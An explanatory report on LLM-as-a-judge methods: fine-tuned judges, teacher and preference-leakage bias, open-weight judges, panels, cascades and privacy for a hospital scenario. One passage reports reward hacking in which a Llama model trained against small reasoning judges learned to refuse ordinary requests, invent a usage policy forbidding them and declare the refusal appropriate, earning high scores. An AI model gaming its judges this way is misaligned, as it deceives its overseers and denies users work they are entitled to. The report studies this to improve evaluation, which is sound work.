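
The trained models did better on average than the closed models of mid-2025. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model, but LMUnit is a language model used as a judge. Their biggest advantage is on the part that tests whether a judge can tell if an answer is on topic. Malik and colleagues built that part much as LLMBar was built, by slightly changing a prompt so that an answer to the new version doesn't fit the original. The judges of 2023 failed on pairs that included such an answer, and the best trained models now get nearly all of them right.

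The fine-tuned judges are still weak at mathematics, where Gemini scores 12 points higher than the better of the two. All four models have trouble with precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u".

Neither JudgeBench nor RewardBench 2 repeats Huang and colleagues' test of whether changing the instructions changes the verdicts. An evaluator can check this by having the judge grade just 50 answers twice, once with the real rubric and once with a criterion reversed. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge isn't using the rubric.

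### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

A fine-tuned judge can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers.

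Some of that drop may occur only because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. But judges retrained on newer answers assessed them better than the old judges did, so unfamiliar answers were part of the problem. The retrained judges still handled older answers well. Training an existing judge further on new answers gave a better balance between old and new than training a new judge on either kind alone.

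The judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, even when the answers came from the same models. A new chatbot or a new group of medicines is therefore a reason for the hospital to test its judge again. Updating the judge need not take much data. Qian and colleagues adapted theirs to each benchmark with 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets, which raised its ordinary accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.5% to 77.9%.

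### Tastes inherited from the teacher

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge trained on a single teacher model inherits the teacher's preferences for long answers, for answers in a particular position and for the teacher's own writing.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much fine-tuned judges prefer their teacher's writing. They trained one Mistral-7B judge on GPT-4's verdicts and another on GPT-3.5's verdicts about the same answers. Each judge then chose between deliberately flawed answers from GPT-4 and better answers from other models. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose the better answer 18% of the time, and the other judge did so 27% of the time. On MT-Bench, the two were about equally accurate.

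The judges learned some of this bias from their teachers' explanations. When the researchers kept only the training examples on which both teachers had given the same verdict, the gap between the judges only shrank from nine points to five. GPT-4 often praised depth and citations in its explanations, and its student sometimes overlooked that an answer was off topic. But both judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of their failures can't come from a preference specific to GPT-4. The general attraction to polished text probably explains more of them.

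Newer closed models still favour themselves and related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures this by comparing a judge's choices with those of people and six unrelated judges. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o mini by 5.3 points more than they did, and GPT-4o mini favoured itself by 10 points more. But judges don't always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o mini marked down the older GPT-4 by 7 points on English answers.

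### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from another model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and tested it with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models judged the trained copies against one another on two public sets of questions.

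To measure the bias for one student, let w be its win rate according to its own teacher and v its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The excess is

(w − m) / m, where m = (w + v) / 2

The leakage score for a pair is the average of the two students' excesses. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, then m is 50% and the excess is 20%.

The effect depends on which judges an evaluator compares. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4% and 21.9%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, perhaps because those two models rate similar writing highly and so also favour each other's students.

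It also weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

| Source of the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 judges | 2.8% |

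The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the student learned from its teacher's preferences between answers instead of copying the teacher's answers. Mixing in answers from people or other models reduced the bias in proportion, but some remained even when the teacher's answers were a small share of the mix.

Style and formatting seem to cause much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell 82% of the time which of the three teachers a student had learned from. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

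Warning GPT-4 about bias did not reduce its bias towards related student models. On human-labelled pairs, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the warning. Correcting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3. Public rankings give much weaker evidence of this bias. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on OpenAI outputs, ranked only 1.33 places higher on average when GPT-4 judged than when people voted.

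A local judge trained on a closed model's verdicts probably shares some of that model's preferences, though Li and colleagues did not test such judges. If the hospital trained its chatbot on GPT-written answers, a local judge trained on GPT's verdicts could score the chatbot too highly. Training the judge on verdicts from another company's model would be safer, but the hospital should still compare the judge's verdicts with its pharmacists'.

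### Agreement with the teacher is not accuracy

Testing a local judge against its teacher can't reveal the mistakes it has copied from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the correct pass or fail verdict on 85 of 100 answers, and the local judge agrees with it on 90. On each of the other 10, one of them is right and the other is wrong, so the local judge's accuracy depends on how many of those 10 it gets right.

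| Disagreements where the teacher was right | Disagreements where the teacher was wrong | Correct verdicts from the local judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 85 |
| 0 | 10 | 95 |

In general, let t be the teacher's accuracy, d the share of answers on which the two disagree, and x the share on which they disagree and the teacher is wrong. The local judge loses d − x of the teacher's correct verdicts and gains x new ones, so its accuracy is

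A = t − (d − x) + x = t − d + 2x

x can be anything from 0 to 0.10, so A lies between 0.75 and 0.95. If the disagreements were unrelated to whether the teacher was right, 15% of them would fall on its mistakes, making x 0.015 and the accuracy 78%. To match the teacher, the local judge needs half of its disagreements to fall on the teacher's mistakes.

Since A − t = 2x − d, people only need to label the answers on which the judges disagree to find out which judge is better. If the judges disagree on 200 of 2,000 graded answers, this costs $400 at $2 per label. To learn how accurate either judge is, the evaluator also has to label a random sample of the answers on which they agree, because both may be wrong, as with the empathy scores in Keeman and Keeman's study.

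In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how badly a shared weakness can mislead. They trained small Qwen3 judges on scores from a teacher model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave only a score, while others also learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. After training, the two kinds agreed with the teacher almost equally well.

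The difference appeared when the judges supplied the rewards for training other models. With judges that gave only a score, the trained models' rewards kept rising, but the teacher's scores for them eventually fell. With judges that reasoned, the teacher's scores rose too, and one small Llama model scored extremely well. It had learned to refuse a request, make up a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. The local judge and its teacher both wrongly gave these refusals high scores. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public test of creative writing, where the Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

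## Untrained open-weight models as judges, alone and in panels

Fine-tuning improves a judge less than it used to, because the models it starts from are better. On JudgeBench, gpt-oss-120B, which had no judge training, beat the fine-tuned FARE-20B. Evaluators can therefore often download a general model and prompt it instead of collecting labels and training a judge.

An untrained judge is also easier to change, because a team can edit the prompt to use a new rubric or download a better model. The contract terms on training with a closed model's outputs don't apply, because the hospital trains nothing. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI coach for dental hygiene students but used their local judges as downloaded. They argue that any model or judge may be out of date within months, so a team needs a repeatable way of choosing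 one more than it needs a recommendation.

### How closely open judges follow closed ones

Researchers often test an untrained open judge by checking whether its scores follow a closed model's. Ruan and colleagues did this on *ExpertLongBench*, where grading with GPT-4o had cost them about $600 at half-price batch rates.

The judge on this benchmark only has to check, item by item, whether the model's document matches the expert's reference. The table shows how closely each judge's scores correlated with GPT-4o's.

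| Judge | Average over ten tasks | Molecule descriptions | Legal case summaries | Statements of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Large, 123B | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
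| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with GPT-4o more closely than OpenAI's own GPT-4o mini did, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen nearly matched the agreement of a Llama ten times its size. Almost any of these judges could replace GPT-4o on molecule descriptions, but the small ones were poor substitutes on statements of facts, which run to thousands of tokens. Statements of facts are one of the four tasks whose data Ruan and colleagues keep private, so the small judges did worst on the kind of material that people most want to keep in-house.

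The comparison uses GPT-4o's scores as the ground truth. This is reasonable, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with each other at kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 in a separate check on four of the tasks. But the researchers compared the open judges only with GPT-4o, not with lawyers or chemists. Closed models can also be poor judges. The researchers tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge of extracted checklists but left it out because it passed most items whatever their quality.

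#### Customer calls that cannot leave the company

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, tested open-weight models as judges for companies that can't send customer data to a closed model's API. They work at Dialpad, which sells phone and customer-support software. The judges graded voice agents that answer requests by calling software tools, such as a hotel search. Each judge read the conversation, the list of tools and the agent's response, and replied only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

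On 313 examples from a public dataset, Qwen3 judges with 8 billion parameters or more agreed with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 80% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version agreed more than 85% of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because the closed judges passed most responses. They passed roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of each agent's responses when they could see the correct tool call, and more when they couldn't. Two judges that each passed 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time. Corrected for that chance agreement, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.53, and 80% to about 0.38.

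It is also unclear how good a standard GPT-5 was. In 200 cases where GPT-5 and Gemini disagreed, two experts from the research team preferred Gemini's verdict 52% of the time and GPT-5's 48%. So an open judge that disagrees with GPT-5 isn't necessarily wrong, but the study can't show how often the Qwen judges were right because nobody compared them with people.

In one of its examples, a user asked for the capital of Jamaica, and the agent correctly answered Kingston. The closed judges passed this answer when they had no reference, but failed it when they could see that the benchmark expected the agent to look it up with a tool. Any judge can miss such a requirement without a reference, so a company that requires look-ups has to put the rule in the judge's prompt, wherever the judge runs.

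#### How much closed judges agree with each other

A local judge can't reasonably be expected to match a closed judge perfectly if two good closed judges often disagree with each other. DeShong and colleagues therefore used the agreement between two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as their baseline. Five judges scored 1,200 pieces of coaching feedback on seven qualities, and the main comparison used 400 of those pieces. The scenarios were synthetic and contained no patient data. The table shows rank correlations for five of the qualities. Each local judge's figure is its average correlation with the two closed judges.

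| Quality | Claude with GPT | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Granite 4.2 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Following instructions | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Safety | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Invented facts | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Qwen and Gemma were each statistically indistinguishable from the baseline on six of the seven qualities, and Granite on only one. The three models are about the same size, so a team can't choose a judge by its parameter count. A model that is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline may still be worse. Gemma's figure for relevance, for example, was 0.16 below the baseline, and the data were consistent with anything from a slight advantage to a shortfall of 0.36.

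The baseline is more worrying, because the two closed judges' safety rankings correlated at only 0.34. Claude gave full marks for safety to 88% of the responses, while GPT gave them to 47%. Going by Claude's scores, the hospital would think the chatbot was nearly ready. Going by GPT's, it would think the chatbot falls short on safety about half the time. Comparing judges with each other can't settle which is right, and DeShong and colleagues also point out that judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. No dental hygiene expert has graded the responses yet.

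Their study includes a useful test that needs no expert. In 35 of the responses, the coach ran on until it hit the length limit, usually adding repeated or unrelated text after its feedback. Four of the judges gave these responses relevance scores between 0.44 and 0.63, compared with nearly 1 for intact responses. Granite gave them 0.98, almost the same as it gave intact ones. A team can make its own broken answers by pasting in text from another conversation, then reject any judge that doesn't score them lower.

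The local judges also had small problems with the required format. Eight percent of Qwen's scores weren't values on the five-point scale, but rounding them barely changed its averages. Gemma's output was missing 1.6% of the scores, and rerunning it on those items produced the same gaps because its temperature was set to zero.

### Small judges with the answer in front of them

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 untrained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges on eight sets of questions about mathematics, science and common sense. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. A program worked out the true verdict from the answer key, which let the researchers measure the judges' accuracy directly.

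The same judges also scored 1,600 news summaries and 80 MT-Bench conversations. The researchers compared the summary scores with human ratings, and the conversation scores with those of two much larger open models. The table shows the five most accurate judges.

| Judge | Right-or-wrong accuracy | Correlation with people on summaries | Correlation with large open models on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
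| Phi-4, 14B | 89.6% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 88.8% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, 14B | 88.2% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Phi-4 was the best judge of whether answers were correct but ranked only ninth of 16 on MT-Bench, where a version of it trained to reason came first. A judge that does well on a hospital's factual questions may therefore not be good at grading tone or empathy.

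When judges had a reference to compare against, size mattered little above about 4 billion parameters. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, reached 88.2%, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 65.5% at its better setting. Some judges were good at only one subject. Limited to ten-token answers, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 95.9% of the mathematics solutions but only 58.7% of the common-sense ones.

The accuracy figures make the judges look better than they are, because many of the solutions were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models under test solved 95% and 82%, so a program that passed every solution would have scored about 89%. The best judges scored only a little better, between 92% and 97% on the mathematics sets. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation doesn't need a large proprietary model. They may be right about checking answers against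 a key, but they left out closed judges because of cost and reproducibility, so the experiment doesn't compare open and closed judges directly.

#### Steady judges and changing instructions

The study also varied the judges' instructions by assigning them personas. When instructed to be lenient, give partial credit and forgive errors, Llama 3.1 8B began to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed under any of six personas.

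Laddha and colleagues treat this steadiness as a strength, and it is one when a prompt is badly worded. But an instruction to give partial credit is also a kind of rubric. A judge that keeps the same standard after such an instruction may understand correctness well, or it may be ignoring part of its prompt, as Huang and colleagues suspected of the fine-tuned judges of 2023. These results don't show which explanation is right. A team that wants an untrained judge because its rubric changes often should still test the judge with a reversed criterion.

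### Open judges compared with people

The worst results come from Tiwari's comparison of two small local judges with nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B was almost perfectly repeatable but often disagreed with people, and Qwen2.5-7B did only a little better. Qwen gave identical scores on all three tries for 92.3% of the answers, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.34. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the judges' poor results.

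The judges' correlation with people varied widely by subject, which the averages over all 300 answers hide. Qwen's correlation was 0.68 on factual questions and 0.51 on mathematics, but about 0.13 on both reasoning and writing. LLaMA did nearly as well as Qwen on facts (0.59), but its correlation on mathematics was only 0.03. Both judges were too generous, Qwen by 9.5 points out of 100 and LLaMA by 23. Both models date from 2024 and were grading GPT-2's mostly very short answers, so a current 30-billion-parameter judge may do much better.

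#### A test for replacing a human rater

In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked the stricter question of whether a model could replace one of several human raters. Their research on how people judge whether an event is plausible requires sets of nearly identical sentences. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball on a soccer field. The judge has to sort these sentences into four grades, from clearly plausible to clearly implausible.

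Eight student researchers rated 120 sentences. The test compares the average kappa between the model and each person with the average kappa between pairs of people. A model passes if, with 95% confidence, its average is no more than 0.05 below the human one. GPT-5.1, at high reasoning effort, averaged 0.530, against 0.529 for the people. Of the six judges tested, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed. The open-weight Qwen3-30B came closest of the rest.

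Greater reasoning effort generally made the judges agree more closely with people, but it wasn't enough for a weaker model to pass the test. Claude passed without its extended reasoning mode, so the underlying model evidently mattered too. The best judge correctly graded only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences, such as the one about the hockey player. These were also the sentences people disagreed about most.

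Baghel and colleagues nonetheless recommend Qwen3-30B for a fully open set-up, because it matched 81.5% of GPT-5.1's decisions about which sets deserved the top grade. They also report that it leads to the same conclusions about their sentence-writing methods, but their figures for the two closed models that wrote sentences cast doubt on that claim. The table shows the share of sentence sets that got the top grade before and after revision.

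| Writer of the sentences | GPT-5.1 as judge: first draft | GPT-5.1 as judge: revised | Qwen3-30B as judge: first draft | Qwen3-30B as judge: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28% | 75% | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 75% | 52% | 56% |

Revision greatly improved the grades from GPT-5.1 but made little difference to those from Qwen. GPT-5.1 had apparently also supplied the feedback for these revisions, so the writers may have learned to satisfy that judge. The sets written by open models also suggest this, since Qwen supplied the feedback there and gave far more top grades after revision. Part of the disagreement between the judges may have another cause, because a top grade also requires the four people to look different in a picture, and the human raters agreed poorly about that. Still, a team that uses a judge's comments to improve its chatbot should measure the improvement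 with a different judge, preferably a human one.

### When a panel beats its best member

If no single open judge is good enough, an evaluator can run several and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right about 85% of answers and their mistakes are unrelated. The vote is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. That would be a large gain without labels or training, but judges tend to find the same answers difficult. The table shows how the vote on 100 answers changes with the overlap in mistakes when each judge makes 15.

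| Where the mistakes fall | Correct verdicts by majority |
|---|---|
| Never on the same answer | 100 |
| Unrelated to one another | 94 |
| All three judges miss the same 10 answers, and their other mistakes are unrelated | 89 |
| All three judges miss the same 15 answers | 85 |
| Two judges at a time miss the same answer | 78 |

The last row shows the worst case, in which 45 mistakes, falling two to a verdict, can make 22 verdicts wrong, and the panel does worse than any of its members.

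Laddha and colleagues give a formula for the effect of shared errors. Let K be the number of judges, ε each judge's error rate and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The share of the panel that is wrong varies from one answer to the next, with a variance of

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

That share always averages ε. The vote fails only when the share passes one half, so a panel helps by keeping the share close to ε on every answer. Adding judges reduces the variance in proportion to their number when ρ is 0, but not at all when ρ is 1. In between, a panel of K judges has the same variance as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges. In the row of the table with 10 shared misses, ρ is about 0.63, so the three judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

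#### What real panels gained

Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel, which combined Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. If the three judges' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have reached about 97%, so shared errors eliminated nearly all of the possible gain. Some of those errors may come from the answer key, because a solution that the checking program misread would count against every judge that graded it correctly.

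The panels on *ExpertLongBench* gained a little more. The majority verdict of the three smallest open judges correlated with GPT-4o at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.80 for the best of them alone. Averaging the scores of the three largest gave 0.883, compared with 0.876 for Qwen2.5-72B. A bad member can also lower a panel's correlation. On statements of facts, the average of the three small judges correlated with GPT-4o at only 0.24, although Mistral Nemo alone reached 0.41.

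Tiwari's two judges show the same problem in scores instead of votes. They correlated with each other at 0.53, higher than either one's correlation with people. These figures imply that putting their scores on the same scale and averaging them would give a correlation with people of about 0.35, barely above Qwen's 0.34. An evaluator who saw only that the judges partly agreed might take that as a sign that they were right.

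Having the judges discuss each case made the results worse. In Laddha and colleagues' debates, three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and could revise their verdicts, for up to five rounds. No panel did better than its strongest member, and the best panel of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. The researchers think that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confidently wrong can lead the others to change a correct verdict. Debate may work better on open-ended questions, which give the judges more to discuss.

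Panels sometimes work well. Laddha and colleagues cite an earlier study, PoLL (2024), in which a varied panel of small models outperformed a single large judge. That panel included two closed models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, so a hospital couldn't use the same one without sending data out. A panel generally has the best chance of working if its members come from different developers and are about equally good. The hospital can check for shared errors by counting how often two judges are wrong about the same conversation, using the few hundred its pharmacists have already graded. If the two judges usually get the same conversations wrong, a third will mostly add computing time, and the memory would be better used for one larger model.

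### Own machines, rented machines and hosted APIs

An open-weight judge protects privacy only if it runs somewhere the data is allowed to go. Laddha and colleagues ran most of their experiments on their institute's own server, but they used Together AI's API for the two large open models that supplied the reference scores on MT-Bench. This was harmless because the questions were public, but judging patients' messages the same way would have meant sending them to an outside company.

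| Where the judge runs | Who handles the text | What the evaluator controls | What the evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own machines | Only the evaluator | Weights, software, logs and deletion | Staff access, backups, and whether any software sends data out |
| Rented machines | The evaluator, on a cloud company's hardware | Weights, software and most logs | The cloud contract, the region, and what happens to the disks afterwards |
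| A hosted API | The host, and perhaps companies it passes requests to | The choice of host and model | Retention, training, staff review, and the exact model version |

The hospital gets the most privacy by running the judge on its own machines, which doesn't always require a data centre. Tiwari ran both judges through Ollama, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. The hospital still has to protect what the judge writes, because a folder of 20,000 verdicts with explanations on a researcher's laptop contains medical information.

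On a rented machine, the hospital installs the model itself and decides what to log. No model provider receives the prompts, so the hospital doesn't have to negotiate over abuse-monitoring logs, safety classifiers or copies kept for 30 days. But the text passes through the memory of the cloud company's computer, and perhaps onto its disks, so the hospital needs the same kind of data-protection contract with that company as with any other data processor. Many hospitals already have one for their ordinary records, which makes this option easier.

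A company that offers an open-weight model through an API applies its own rules on storing and reviewing data, just as the maker of a closed model does. A routing service such as OpenRouter may send each request to a different company, so a hospital would have to check every company's terms or restrict its requests to one company.

Hosted APIs are still useful for choosing a judge, because the hospital can later run the same weights in-house. It can invent 200 conversations, have its pharmacists grade them, and send them to half a dozen open models through a hosted API for a few dollars. It can then download the model whose grades best match the pharmacists' and use it on real conversations. Before relying on that model, the hospital should rerun the 200 conversations on its own machine, because the host may use different numerical precision and settings.

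## Combining local and closed judges, and hiding data from the provider

A local judge may grade most conversations well and fail only on the difficult ones. The hospital could then use it for the easy cases and pay a closed model for the rest. This arrangement is a cascade, and it has three steps:

1. A cheap judge grades every answer and gives a confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own verdict.
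2. A program compares the confidence with a threshold. If the confidence is high enough, the verdict stands.
3. If it is too low, the program sends the answer to a stronger judge, whose verdict replaces the cheap one.

The cheap judge grades everything, so the average cost per answer is

cost = c + s × C

Here c is the cheap judge's cost per answer, C is the strong judge's, and s is the share of answers that the program escalates. The table applies the formula to the company that grades a million conversations a month, with 30% escalated.

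| First judge | Second judge | Cascade, per month | Second judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | $450 + $10,800 = $11,250 | $36,000 |
| Trained local judge | Fable 5.2 | $8,500 + $10,800 = $19,300 | $36,000 |
| Trained local judge | Sonnet 5.5 | $8,500 + $2,700 = $11,200 | $9,000 |

The local judge costs $8,500 no matter how many conversations it escalates. A cascade that escalates to Fable saves money as long as it escalates less than 76% of the conversations. For Sonnet, the limit is about 6%.

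### An early cascade with GPT-4

Everything depends on whether the first judge is less confident when it is wrong. With an open-weight judge, the program can read the probability of every possible token and compute the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its bets:

H = −Σ p ln p

If a judge gives PASS a probability of 0.9 and FAIL 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. At 0.5 each, it is 0.69, the highest possible for two options.

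Huang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all tokens in a fine-tuned judge's reply, then subtracted the same figure for the base model to isolate the confidence that came from judge training. They sent GPT-4 the half of each test where the judge was least confident. The table shows the results with JudgeLM-7B as the first judge.

| Test | JudgeLM alone | Cascade | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
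| Safety comparisons | 82.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's test | 82.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's test | 68.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's test | 45.3% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

This approach averaged 1.4 points below GPT-4 in accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as on par, at half the API cost. That saving leaves out the cost of running JudgeLM. The confidence measure clearly worked. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM judged 80% of the highest-confidence half correctly, compared with 68% of a random half. Plain entropy, without subtracting the base model's, identified reliable verdicts about as well.

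### JEV-as-a-Judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of a cascade. The first judge was Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities and writes no text, and the second was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On its own, Jev was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 over 4,850 judgments. In a separate price test, Jev cost 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, or 0.36% of GPT-6's $12.18.

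That small average gap hides large ones.

| What the judge has to assess | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Quality of a chat reply | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Whether supplied evidence supports an answer | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

Jev was also 7 points behind on expert knowledge, 13 on code and 14 on mathematics. It keeps up only when a judge can reach the verdict by reading the text, without having to work anything out. In the hospital's case, Jev could probably tell whether an answer contradicts the reference, but it might miss a wrong dose that the chatbot calculated from a patient's weight.

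Jev's confidence reveals most of these weak spots. When its confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 (94.7% and 94.4%). When its confidence was lower, GPT-6 was more accurate (75.0%, compared with 67.7% for Jev).

For the main test, Li and colleagues showed Jev each pair of answers in both orders, averaged the probabilities, and escalated every pair whose average was below 0.9. They had fixed that threshold before looking at the test results. They later ran the cascade live on two new sets of difficult pairs, with a stricter threshold for each.

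| Test | Pairs escalated | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cascade's cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Both together | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| Live test, 570 pairs | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges made different mistakes there, and Jev was confident on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. On hard material the cascade kept GPT-6's accuracy but saved much less. In the combined result, 31.5% of the pairs accounted for about 41% of the cost, because the cascade escalated JudgeBench pairs more often and each one cost more. A budget based on the average price per call would be too low.

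The 0.36% cost figure applies to Jev alone, not to the cascade. An earlier version of the paper tested the same cascade on a smaller test, more than half of which came from JudgeBench, and reported that the cascade retained 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its fee.

A judge's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right when the worse answer is well written. Among pairs that Jev judged with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 7 of 136 when the two answers shared a style. Confidence was no guide when judges had to check long replies for invented facts without a reference. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were all close to chance on these replies, but their average confidences were above 0.9.

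### Mistakes that both judges make

A cascade can't correct a mistake that the first judge makes confidently, and escalating doesn't help if the second judge makes the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three cheap language models had answered the items behind Jev's most confident errors on seven sets of graded-scale judgments. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

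Their cascades therefore gained little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that started with Jev and used one of those three models as the second judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Most did save money, and on seven of nine sets a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. GPT-6 is a much stronger second judge and corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, which helps explain why Li and colleagues got better results.

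The cascade saves little or nothing if the first judge is too weak. In one case reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the first judge did little better than chance, and the cascade had to escalate 92% to 100% of the items to keep 97% of the strong judge's performance.

### Setting the threshold

No threshold suits every kind of material, so an evaluator has to choose one on labelled examples of its own. Li and colleagues recommend about 100, graded by both judges. For each example, let d be 1 if the cascade is right and the strong judge wrong, −1 if the cascade is wrong and the strong judge right, and 0 otherwise. They pick the threshold that escalates least while meeting this condition:

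mean of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, so the condition is met only if that estimate is a loss of at most two points. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lowered accuracy by two points, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points. The rule therefore gave a threshold of 0.95, which did not lower accuracy.

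In simulations, thresholds chosen using the plain average lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. The pessimistic rule cut that share to about 5% with roughly 100 labels, and to less than 1% when the researchers set separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench.

### What a cascade still sends out

*Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains that Jev is a hosted service whose users send their text to the API of its maker, TypeSafe. A cascade from Jev to GPT-6 therefore reduces the bill but makes privacy worse, because it sends every conversation to TypeSafe and many of them to a second outside company.

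A cascade protects data only if its first judge runs locally. Li and colleagues tried this with several open-weight judges in front of GPT-6.

| Local first judge | RewardBench: pairs kept in-house | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 | JudgeBench: pairs kept in-house | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | +0.2 points | 4% | −0.4 points |
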